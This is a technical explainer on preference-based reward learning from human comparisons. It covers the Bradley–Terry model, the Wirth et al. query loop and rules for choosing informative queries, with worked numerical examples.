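# Actively Querying Human Preferences in Reward Learning, and How the Loop Fails

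## Learning what people want from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for training a computer system on a task when nobody can write a formula that measures success. A person looks at two examples of the system's behaviour and says which is better. A program turns many such answers into a numerical score for behaviour, then searches for behaviour that scores highly. In the active form, the program also chooses which two examples the person judges next. The preference-based approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the approach to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011.

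### Why a reward is hard to write down

In reinforcement learning, the system normally receives a number called a reward after each action, and training tries to maximize the total. Somebody has to write the rule that produces this number. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes four ways this goes wrong. First, a system can collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, the reward has to both define the goal and guide the system towards it, and a rule that does one well may do the other badly. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a treatment-planning problem, ought to carry an infinitely negative reward. This breaks the standard algorithms, so designers settle for an arbitrary large negative number.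 Fourth, when several aims compete, the designer must specify how much of one to trade for another, even though nobody may know the right amount.

Ordinary chores present the same problem. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear what that function should be, although anyone can recognise a clean table. A person could instead demonstrate the task and let the system infer the aim, but this fails when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. A system that learns only from demonstrations also can't get feedback on behaviour better than the demonstrator's. Judging behaviour is easier for a person than writing the reward function or performing the task.

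### Comparing and scoring

A person can compare two behaviours instead of scoring each one out of ten. The argument for comparison goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people discriminate between two stimuli more reliably than they assign a value to one.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task went to 100 people, some of whom gave numbers while the others compared pairs of items. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. The converted numbers produced more errors in all seven tasks, which suggests that people don't compare items by privately scoring each one and checking which score is higher. For the areas of circles, the error rate was 18% from numbers and 6% from direct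 comparison; for distances between cities, it was 46% and 17%. The gap was only two percentage points for advertising taglines, which had no right answer, so "error" meant disagreement among the subjects. People also finished the comparison version of every task sooner.

Experts show the same pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings by both comparison and rating. The specialists' agreement, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues gave practising lawyers documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Rankings from the lawyers' comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. Checklist scores had a correlation of only 0.150 and took more than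 twice as long to produce. The gap is so large partly because a detailed checklist can miss qualities that its writer did not foresee, which a single overall mark might still catch.

Some evidence favours ratings over comparisons. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 volunteers trained simulated robots by both methods. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons and found comparing more demanding, and the robots trained on ratings performed about as well or better. However, the ratings had only two grades, good and bad, and each required watching one clip, while a comparison required watching two. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) recommends using both methods. A few ratings are enough to show roughly where an item stands, though a thumbs-up means different things to different people. Comparisons give only relative information,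 but they separate close contenders better. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) supports this last point, finding that comparisons need far fewer answers than ratings to produce a fine-grained ranking. The methods below rely on comparisons mainly because a system needs such a ranking to tell good behaviour from slightly better behaviour.

### The vocabulary

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions recorded in one run of the system. For a walking robot, a state might be the positions and speeds of its joints, and an action might be the forces its motors apply. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. A *query* is the pair of trajectories that the person sees, and a *comparison* is the person's answer.

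*Utility* is the score for trajectories that the system estimates from comparisons. Wirth and colleagues prefer this word to "reward" because the estimate can change as answers arrive, and because it need not match what the person has in mind as long as it leads to the same best policy. A *reward model* is a neural network that computes the estimated utility, often by scoring each step and adding up the scores. Christiano and colleagues used this method to score the clips of one to two seconds that they showed people instead of whole runs. The person's answer covers the whole clip, so the fitting procedure has to work out which steps led to it.

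The method is best known for training language models, where a trajectory is one response to a prompt and people compare two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

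### The Bradley–Terry model

People contradict themselves and one another, so a system that took each answer as a fact would soon hold impossible beliefs. The usual remedy is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each answer as a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the difference in utility. For two trajectories *a* and *b* with utilities U(a) and U(b):

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

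When the two utilities are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is 0.50. A gap of 0.2 makes the exponential 0.82 and the probability 0.55, so the person picks the better trajectory only slightly more often than chance. A gap of 2 makes the exponential 0.14 and the probability 0.88. In the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

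Fitting runs the formula backwards. The answers are known and the utilities are not, so the program looks for the utilities under which the observed answers would have been most probable. It multiplies together the probabilities that the formula assigns to all the answers, a product that statisticians call the likelihood, and adjusts the utilities until the product is as large as possible. In practice it maximises the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

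log-likelihood = Σ log [1 / (1 + exp(−(U(winner) − U(loser))))]

If people compare a single pair 100 times and choose *a* 88 times and *b* 12 times, the likelihood peaks where the predicted probability of choosing *a* equals the observed share, 0.88. The fitted reward gap is then the natural logarithm of 88/12, or 1.99. If the split were 55 to 45, the gap would be 0.20.

Nobody can compare every pair of trajectories 100 times, so the program computes utility from a trajectory's features instead of fitting a separate number for each trajectory. An answer about one pair then changes the estimates for other trajectories that share those features. Liu and colleagues point out that if utility is a weighted sum of features, the fit becomes a routine logistic regression on the differences between the two trajectories' features. A reward model replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and maximises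 the same log-likelihood.

Christiano and colleagues corrected for human carelessness by assuming that people answer one question in ten at random. The plain formula implies that mistakes vanish as the gap grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even on an easy question. With the correction, the predicted probability for a gap of 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.84, and it never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap. As a result, one slip on an obvious pair distorts the fit less.

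Comparisons determine only differences in utility. Adding five points to every trajectory's utility changes neither the differences nor the probability of any answer. A utility of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a system cannot learn from comparisons alone whether its best behaviour is good or only the least bad. Shah and colleagues note that even differences can be recovered only between items connected by a chain of comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs, their answers can't be used to compare a poem with a program. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites a stricter classical condition, that chains of wins must lead from every item to every other. A trajectory that has won all its comparisons violates this condition. Raising its estimated utility always makes the recorded answers more probable, so the estimate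 grows without limit unless the program penalises large values.

The model also assumes that one number per trajectory can explain all the answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact test of this assumption. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds that people prefer one trajectory to another equal the difference in their utilities, so for any three trajectories A, B and C, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Human answers can break this rule when some differences are easier to see than others. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the majority is right about all three pairs, but only the difference between B and C is conspicuous. In Xing's example, the log odds for that pair are five times those for each of the other two pairs. The best-fitting utilities then rank B above A, and collecting more answers of the same kind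 does not correct the error.

The one large test of how much this matters in practice is fairly reassuring. Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two language models. In these votes, 4.2% of the pattern did not fit any single score, and sampling noise alone would have produced about 2.5%. After allowing for noise, the loss was only about 0.0013 bits per comparison. However, the votes pool many people and prompts, so they could hide larger misfits in particular kinds of question.

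### Why the questions need choosing

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. Most answers carry less than one bit. If the system can already predict with 88% confidence which trajectory the person will prefer, the answer carries at most 0.53 bits. Xing shows that a person who cannot see the relevant difference and guesses gives perfectly unpredictable answers that reveal nothing about utility.

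Trajectories, by contrast, are easy to generate, at least in simulation, and the number of possible queries grows with the square of the number of trajectories. A thousand trajectories make 499,500 pairs. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds per query on average. At four seconds each, comparing every pair would take 555 hours. The researchers instead collected 700 answers for each simulated robot task and nearly matched the results of training with the true reward. For Atari games, they estimated that about 5,000 answers took five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Expert judgement costs far more. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time in their study at about $48,500, for some 3,000 judgements of both kinds.

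When only a few answers are available, a poor question wastes one of them. Goldberger and Rudi give the example of comparing two items that turn out to be the worst in a pool. The answer may be perfectly clear, but it gives almost no information about which items are best. Since each answer provides at most one bit, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) draws the usual conclusion that the system should select each query for the information it is likely to yield.

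### Fixed, random and chosen comparisons

A system can collect comparisons in three ways, and much confusion about the value of active querying comes from mixing them up. With a *fixed dataset*, people answer all the queries before training, and the program fits the utility once. In a *random loop*, the improved policy keeps producing new trajectories, and the program draws random pairs from them and uses people's answers to update the utility. An *active loop* works the same way, except that the program picks the pairs using a selection rule, a formula that ranks the possible queries.

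Unlike a fixed dataset, an active loop uses fresh trajectories and chooses among them. If it does better, either difference could be the cause. The fair way to test the effect of choosing is to compare the loop with a *random baseline*, which is the same loop with the same number of answers but with queries drawn at random.

Christiano and colleagues ran all three. When they used only answers from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy reached situations that the early clips did not contain. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. The benefit of choosing which pairs to compare was much less clear. Their selection rule favoured pairs on which several separately trained reward models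 disagreed, and on some tasks it did worse than drawing pairs at random.

A learning system can also choose its questions without collecting new behaviour. The method in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) searches a fixed pool of recorded trajectories for the most informative pairs and asks a person to compare only those. This suits cases where trying out new behaviour would be dangerous or slow, but the questions can only cover behaviour already in the pool.

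The theoretical results are more encouraging than the Atari and robot experiments. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) shows that when utilities are weighted sums of features, learning from pairs the system did not choose is generally hard if answers are noisy, but a system that chooses its pairs can learn efficiently. The proof assumes the system can construct the pairs it asks about, and constructed examples may make no sense to the person judging them.

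## The four-step loop and undominated trajectories

A system can avoid senseless examples by asking only about behaviour it has produced itself. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) does this in a four-step loop. The program fits a utility to the answers so far, changes the policy to score better on that utility, runs the new policy to collect fresh trajectories, and asks a person to compare the most promising one with the best found earlier. It then repeats the loop with the new answer included. "Model-free" means the program needs no equations or simulator describing how the world responds to its actions, which many earlier methods required.

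### Fitting the utility

The program describes each state *s* by a list of numbers, its features φ(s). For a whole trajectory τ it adds these lists up, giving later states slightly less weight:

ψ(τ) = φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The experiments used γ = 0.98, so a state 50 steps into the run counts about 36% as much as the first. The utility is a weighted sum of the trajectory's features, with one weight in the list *w* for each feature:

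U(τ) = w · ψ(τ)

The same weights also give a utility for each single state, w · φ(s), which the program needs when it improves the policy. Each answer becomes a constraint on the weights:

w · (ψ(winner) − ψ(loser)) > 0

The program looks for weights that violate as few constraints as possible. Many different weights may satisfy every constraint, some of them only narrowly, so Wirth and colleagues also reward wide margins between winners and losers. They tried two ways of doing this.

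One method is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly and exactly. It keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and maximises the sum of the margins, with violations counting double. The other method is Bayesian and computes a posterior, the probabilities of different weights given the answers so far. The likelihood of each answer mixes a strict rule, which gives 1 to weights that agree with the answer and 0 to the rest, with the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. With *n* answers, the strict rule has a share of (n − 1)/n and the curve has 1/n, so satisfying one more answer always counts for more than widening the margins on the others. No formula gives this posterior directly, so the method draws 100,000 samples from it and uses either the most probable sample or the average. Sampling took between 80 and 150 seconds, while the linear program took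 less than a tenth of a second.

### Improving the policy by a limited amount

The program next estimates Q(s, a), the expected total utility of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following its current policy. It can use every step it has recorded, because changing the weights changes the steps' scores but not what happened in them.

It then looks for a policy with a higher average Q, but limits how far the policy may move. The limit uses relative entropy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

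KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s, a) log [p(s, a) / q(s, a)] ≤ ε

Here q(s, a) is how often the old policy reaches state *s* and takes action *a*, and p(s, a) is the same frequency for the new one. The sum is zero when the two are identical. A further constraint holds the average features of the visited states fixed during the update. The solution multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with Q:

p(s, a) ∝ q(s, a) · exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η]

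V(s) is a baseline for the state, and the limit ε determines η. A smaller ε gives a larger η and a smaller change in the policy. Suppose a robot in a single state turns left or right with equal probability, and the Q for turning left is higher by 1. With ε = 0.11, η is about 1 and the probability of turning left rises to 0.73. With ε = 0.33, it rises to 0.88. Eliminating right turns altogether would require an ε of 0.69.

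Limiting the size of each policy update also helps keep the questions informative. If the policy jumped straight to the apparent optimum, its trajectories would be nearly identical, and comparing them would teach the program little. Small steps keep some randomness in the policy, so each batch of trajectories stays varied.

### Choosing the next query

In the experiments, the new policy produced ten trajectories per turn. The program scored them with the newly fitted utility and selected the one with the highest expected score. The person compared that trajectory with the current best, and the winner became the current best for the next turn. In the first turn the program had no utility yet, so it asked for two comparisons of randomly chosen trajectories.

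This rule doesn't choose queries to reduce the program's uncertainty. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017), a doctoral thesis that extends the method, describes the rule as asking the expert to confirm an expected improvement. Some exploration happens anyway, because the program can only pick from a batch produced by a partly random policy.

### One turn by hand

Suppose a delivery robot's trajectories have two features, progress in metres and the number of bumps into furniture. Fix the weight on progress at 1 and call the unknown weight on bumps *w*, so that U = progress + w × bumps. Three trajectories are available:

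- a = (2, 1), with utility 2 + w
- b = (3, 3), with utility 3 + 3w
- c = (4, 2), with utility 4 + 2w

The person first compares *a* with *b* and prefers *a*. This preference implies 2 + w > 3 + 3w, so w < −0.5. Each bump therefore lowers the reward by more than half a metre of progress raises it.

The new batch contains *c*, and the program asks the person to compare it with the current best, *a*. The person will prefer *c* if 4 + 2w > 2 + w, or w > −2, and *a* if w < −2. Either answer removes part of the remaining range of w. Comparing *c* with *b* would have been useless, since *c* makes more progress with fewer bumps and so scores higher for every weight still possible.

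To calculate the scores, suppose that the person makes no mistakes and that the program initially treats all values of *w* between −3.5 and 0 as equally likely and scores trajectories using the average of the remaining range.

| Answers so far | Remaining range of *w* | Average *w* | U(a) | U(b) | U(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 to 0 | −1.75 | 0.25 | −2.25 | 0.50 |
| *a* over *b* | −3.5 to −0.5 | −2.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 | 0.00 |
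| *a* over *b*, then *a* over *c* | −3.5 to −2 | −2.75 | −0.75 | −5.25 | −1.50 |
| *a* over *b*, then *c* over *a* | −2 to −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.50 |

After the first answer, *a* and *c* have equal scores. The answer "*a* over *c*" then lowers all three scores, even though the person preferred *a* and was not asked about *b*. The fall in *a*'s score is harmless because only differences between scores matter, and *a*'s lead has grown from 0 to 0.75 over *c* and from 3 to 4.5 over *b*. Wirth and colleagues call any change in the utility as answers come in "drift", even a helpful one like this. The next policy update will push the robot towards slower, more careful driving.

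Suppose that update yields *d* = (1, 0), a slow run without any bumps. Its utility is 1 whatever *w* is, while the utility of *a* must now be below zero, so the program can predict with certainty that the person will prefer *d*. Asking would reveal nothing new about the weight, but it would still make *d* the new current best. The loop's rule for choosing queries doesn't distinguish between learning about the weight and improving the current best.

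Fixing the weight on progress also built in the assumption that progress is good. The linear program makes no such assumption. From "*a* over *b*" alone, it would set both weights to −1, penalizing progress because the winner made less of it. The answer "*a* over *c*" would not correct this error, since *a* again made less progress and won. The answer "*c* over *a*" would correct it, giving +1 for progress and −1 for bumps.

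### What "undominated" means

A trajectory is *undominated* if the person has not yet preferred any other trajectory to it. Trajectories that nobody has seen meet this condition trivially, so the loop considers only those that have been compared. The *current best* is the undominated trajectory that the program tests new ones against.

The definition depends on the person's answers, not on scores. In the example, *a* stays undominated until the person has chosen *d*, even though the program can already determine what the choice will be. The definition also differs from the one in decision theory, where an option is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect and better in some. In that sense *c* dominates *b*, but no answer shows this. In the loop's sense *a* dominates *b*, even though *b* made more progress.

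A trajectory is only provisionally undominated. Wirth and colleagues ideally want a policy that maximizes the probability of the truly undominated trajectories, but finding these would require every possible comparison. They instead use the trajectories that are undominated in the comparisons made so far, and rely on the policy to keep producing new ones to compare against them.

If every query compares a new trajectory with the current best, exactly one of the trajectories shown is undominated at any time. Each answer adds one trajectory and produces one loser, so *n* answers leave *n* losers and one winner. As Wirth notes, choosing a query then requires considering only as many pairs as there are trajectories, instead of all pairs among them. Random pairs can leave more than one trajectory undominated. For example, if *a* beats *b* and *e* beats *f*, the answers don't determine whether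 *a* or *e* is better.

### Three hard cases

Suppose two robots start in different states, one a metre from its goal and the other ten metres away behind a sofa. The person prefers the run that reaches the goal, but it may have succeeded because of its starting position rather than its driving. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons. The 2016 paper assumes that all trajectories begin in the same state. To allow for several starting states, it adds an imaginary state before them, from which the real one is reached at random. This makes the mathematics consistent, but a run with a lucky start can still become the current best and beat better-driven runs that had worse starts. The survey suggests subtracting the expected value of each starting state before interpreting the comparison. Otherwise, the safe course is to keep a separate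 current best for each starting state.

**Incomparable trajectories.** A person may be unable to rank two trajectories when one is better on one criterion and worse on another. If the person gives no answer, both remain undominated, and the loop must keep a set of current bests instead of one. If the program forces a choice, it discards one of them arbitrarily. Recording a tie does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose a person cannot rank *a* = (2, 1) against *c* = (4, 2), and still cannot do so when *a* improves to (2, 0). Two ties would give both versions of *a* the same utility as *c*, and so the same utility as each other, although one is plainly better, so a single score cannot represent this pattern. Wirth and colleagues found that none of the utility-based methods in their survey could return a set of policies representing different trade-offs, and they suggest learning a utility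 with several dimensions.

Suppose the person prefers *a* to *b* but presses the wrong key. Now *a* counts as dominated and *b* becomes the current best. Later trajectories are compared with *b*, so one that is worse than *a* can become the current best. The 2016 loop never corrects this directly, because it draws challengers only from the newest batch. Since losing trajectories never return, the answers can't form a cycle, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, that would reveal an error.

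How much a wrong answer damages the utility depends on how the program fits it. If the program treats answers as certain, "*b* over *a*" rules out every weight below −0.5, perhaps including the true one. The mixed likelihood of 2016 is less drastic, but its penalty for contradicting an answer grows with the number of answers, n. Weights that violate an answer get a factor of at most 1/(2n), and weights that satisfy it get at least 1 − 1/(2n), so the penalty is at least 19-fold with ten answers and 49-fold with 25. Several correct answers can still outweigh a wrong one, but only if they bear on the same weights.

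Wirth's thesis makes two changes that help. It uses the logistic curve alone, so the penalty for violating an answer no longer grows with the number of answers. It also allows any trajectory seen so far to be compared with the current best, so one that lost because of a mistaken answer can still be recovered. If that trajectory then beats the one it lost to, both have a loss, and the latest answer has to decide which is the current best. Mistakes on easy pairs do the most harm, but many mistakes will do little, since people err most often on close pairs, where the wrong trajectory is nearly as good as the right one.

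### Where the loop came from

The four steps go back to Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. They were working on swarms of small robots, where there were no accurate simulators and nobody could demonstrate what a single robot should do. In their loop, the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it, the program fits a utility to the rankings, and the robot trains itself on that utility before the next demonstration.

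The expert ranked each new policy against the whole archive of earlier ones. A complete ranking of 39 policies contains 741 ordered pairs, whereas comparing each new policy only with the current best gives 38 pairs. The full ranking gives much more information about mediocre behaviour but takes the expert more work. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the question to whether the new demonstration improves on the best earlier one. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) had the user watch only the new demonstration and compare it with their memory of the best. This halves the viewing but makes the answer depend on the user's memory.

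The 2011 program also rewarded novelty explicitly. It described a run by the share of time the robot spent in each sensor pattern it had encountered. Patterns it had never encountered had a weight of zero, so the utility alone gave the robot no reason to look for anything new. Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for policies that differed from those in the archive, and adjusted the bonus according to how often new policies succeeded.

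They proved that this works in a simple case, where the robot must travel from left to right along a row of *N* positions. A random change to the best policy so far has a probability of at least 1/(eN), or about 3.7% for ten positions, of getting the robot exactly one position further. If the novelty bonus is small enough, the program then selects the changed policy and shows it to the expert.

The main experiment simulated a robot in a maze where many places looked alike to its short-range sensors. A formula simulated the expert's preferences, favoring trajectories that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations over 41 runs. An evolutionary search that used the expert's judgements directly, without learning a utility, needed 140. With two robots that had to explore together, the learned utility made the search about ten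 times faster.

Searching only for novelty, without using preferences, did badly in the maze. But on a grid of only 16 squares, it found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, while the preference-based loop needed about 30. A program can find good behaviour by chance in a small enough world, before it has learned what the person wants.

### When to stop and ask

Every loop of this kind needs a rule for how much to optimise between questions. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues contrasts greedy with interleaved querying. In *greedy querying*, the program fully optimises its current objective, then shows the person a trajectory from the resulting policy. In *interleaved querying*, it stops early, asks, and continues with a revised objective. Other methods ask the person about every pair of trajectories they generate, which is practical only when answers are very easy to get.

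Greedy querying uses the person's time well, because each question concerns the best behaviour that the program can find. Its weakness is that early objectives are often wrong. For example, after "*a* over *b*", the linear program gives both progress and bumps a weight of −1, so full optimisation would produce a delivery robot that stands still. The person would reject this behaviour in favour of *a*, and that one answer would correct the sign of the progress weight, so the question would be useful. But fully optimising the wrong objective first would be a poor use of trial runs, especially on a real robot.

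The 2014 method queries greedily. The 2011 and 2012 methods stop their search after a set number of rounds, while the 2016 loop and the method of Christiano and colleagues query after a single policy update. A designer can choose the ratio of runs to questions by weighing the burden of each. Ten runs per answer suits a robot that can practise alone while an expert does other work.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, interleaving changes the utility during training, so the latest policy may no longer be the best one the program has. If an answer shows that bumps are worse than the program assumed, a more cautious policy from five turns ago may now score higher than the current one. Wirth notes that other methods either ignore this problem or perform many policy updates after each new utility. The thesis instead re-scores all earlier policies under the new utility and starts the next update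 from the highest-scoring one.

### Results on three tasks

Wirth and colleagues tested the loop on three standard simulated tasks. A program took the person's place and chose whichever trajectory had the higher total true reward, which was hidden from the learner. After the first turn, the learner received one answer per turn. They ran each task 20 times and compared three ways of fitting the utility: the linear program, the most probable posterior sample and the posterior average.

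The gridworld, taken from the 2014 study, is easy for ordinary reinforcement learning but hard for learning from preferences, because different squares have similar rewards and the answers do little to distinguish them. The new loop outperformed the 2014 method within about 25 answers. The linear program did better than sampling from the posterior, which suggests that solving a simplified problem exactly can work better than solving the full problem approximately.

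In the bicycle task, the policy had to keep a simulated bicycle upright for 50 time steps, with continuous states and actions. Over 25 turns, the linear program and the posterior average performed almost equally well, and both did better than the most probable sample. The researchers warn against comparing this result directly with the 2014 one, because the earlier method had a model of the bicycle.

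The swing-up task, in which a hanging pendulum must be swung upright, used 700 features, far more than the 40 or so answers available. The linear program was the fastest to reach a reward of about −1,900, a level that all three variants then had difficulty exceeding. They eventually converged; the most probable sample did so soonest, and the posterior average performed worst. No fitting method was best on all three tasks, but the one that needed the least computation was competitive on each.

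Wirth and colleagues conclude from these results, and from a fourth task called Acrobot, that "complex directed exploration might be unnecessary". Directed exploration means steering the system towards behaviour it is uncertain about. They argue that random variation is enough if the program can control how quickly the variation fades, which it does through the limit ε.

The experiments support the narrower claim that a loop without directed exploration can learn these tasks from a few dozen answers. Only one of the three tasks, the gridworld, included a competing method with directed exploration. That method used the expected utility of selection, which is the expected utility of whichever shown trajectory the person will prefer. It also fitted its utility and improved its policy differently, so its worse performance does not show which difference mattered. The researchers did not run their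 own loop with directed exploration or random queries. They also tuned ε by hand on these tasks, and the simulated person never made a mistake.

A year later, Wirth compared four selection rules in a revised version of the loop and reported an advantage for one that chooses the query expected to change the program's estimates most. This qualifies the earlier conclusion without overturning it. The thesis still generates trajectories by random variation, on the grounds that directed methods scale poorly to problems with many dimensions, but the choice among those trajectories benefits from some direction.

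Later theory makes a similar division. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines randomised exploration with a deliberate choice of comparisons, and proves performance guarantees for the combination. It uses randomness because the main alternative, which assumes every uncertain option is as good as it could plausibly be, is very hard to compute. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* makes a stronger case for deliberate exploration when a system starts from an existing set of comparisons. These may be biased, cover the wrong behaviour or come from a poor judge, and random variation around a policy trained on them could take a long time to reach the behaviour they left out.

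## What makes a question informative

The 2016 loop queries the trajectory that the program expects to be best. Many other selection rules rank queries by how much the answer is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about the utility. In the delivery robot example, comparing *a* with *c* was a good question by this standard, because either answer would halve the remaining range of the weight on bumps.

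### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, extended this halving to people who sometimes make mistakes. As *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) explains, the program updates a belief instead of eliminating weights outright. It multiplies the probability of each candidate weight by the chance that a person with that weight would have given the answer. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the *volume removed*. The program then rescales them to add up to one again.

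The rule picks the query that removes the most volume even if the less helpful answer comes back. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the score as

score = min { E[1 − P(*a* preferred, given w)], E[1 − P(*b* preferred, given w)] }

where E is an average over the current posterior. If *p* is the average predicted probability that the person prefers *a*, the score is simply the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the program considers both answers equally likely.

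In a driving simulator, Sadigh and colleagues learned the utility faster with this rule than with methods that did not choose their queries. But the score depends only on *p*, which is a serious flaw.

### The identical pair

Suppose only two utilities, U₁ and U₂, are possible, and they are equally likely. One query shows two identical trajectories. A person with either utility picks at random, so the program learns nothing from the answer. In a second query, a person with U₁ prefers trajectory *a* with probability 0.9, and a person with U₂ does so with probability 0.1, so the program can use the answer to update which utility is more likely.

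Volume removal gives both queries the maximum score of 0.5. Suppose the person answers *a* to the identical pair. The program multiplies both probabilities by 0.5, so each falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and rescaling brings both back to 0.50. After the same answer to the second query, U₁ falls to 0.45 and U₂ to 0.05, and rescaling gives 0.90 and 0.10. Both answers remove half the volume, but only the second changes the rescaled probabilities. The score measures how much probability is removed in total, not whether one utility loses more than the other.

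Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that an identical pair always gets the maximum score. They used a variant of the score that averages over the two answers, 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², which also peaks at 0.5. They argue that volume removal worked in practice only because computers could not solve its optimisation problem properly. The search tended to stop at a local optimum, which can be more informative than the global one.

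Questions can also be hard to answer when the two options are nearly identical. In one example, a household robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. The query that splits the range in half is a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anyone could see.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query with the highest information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the utility:

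gain = H(w) − E[H(w, given the answer)]

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability *p* it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). That comes to 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits when one outcome has probability 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain. The same gain can be written in terms of the answer:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer, given w)]

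The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's expected uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the utility. For the identical pair, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the second query, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Volume removal rewards the program's uncertainty without subtracting the person's, so it can't separate questions the person finds hard to answer from other questions whose answers are hard to predict.

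This subtraction makes the rule favour easy questions without a separate term for easiness. It also takes no more computation, since both scores use the same predicted probabilities. However, the rule's accuracy depends on the model of the person. Under Bradley–Terry, a question is easy whenever the utilities are far apart. If the difference is large but hard to notice, as in Xing's example, the rule treats a difficult question as easy.

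*APReL* (2021), a software library that implements several selection rules, describes another way to avoid near-identical pairs. In this method, the program also scores a query higher when the candidate utilities behind its two trajectories disagree more.

### Expected belief change

An earlier rule already avoided the identical pair. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, chose the query whose answer should move the posterior furthest:

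change = Σ P(answer) × ∫ |P(θ) − P(θ, given the answer)| dθ

The sum runs over the two possible answers. In their method, θ describes the policy that the person has in mind, but the formula also works when θ describes a utility. With two equally likely utilities, it reduces to the difference between the probability of an answer under one utility and its probability under the other. The identical pair therefore scores 0, and the second query scores 0.8.

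Two more queries show how the rules differ:

| Query | Chance of *a* under U₁ | Chance of *a* under U₂ | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Expected belief change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite preferences | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Clear under U₁ only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Same clear preference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

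Volume removal correctly gives a low score to the last query, whose answer the program can predict. But it ranks the identical pair above the third query, which does carry some information.

Wilson and colleagues tested their rule on four standard control tasks, with a program answering in place of a person. In Mountain Car, where a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by the rule. Random queries often showed nearly identical behaviours, and later queries resembled earlier ones. The rule also clearly helped in a pole-balancing task. It helped little in Acrobot, because random queries found the target after 25 answers. It also made little difference in the bicycle task, where runs started close to balance and random queries easily separated good policies from bad ones.

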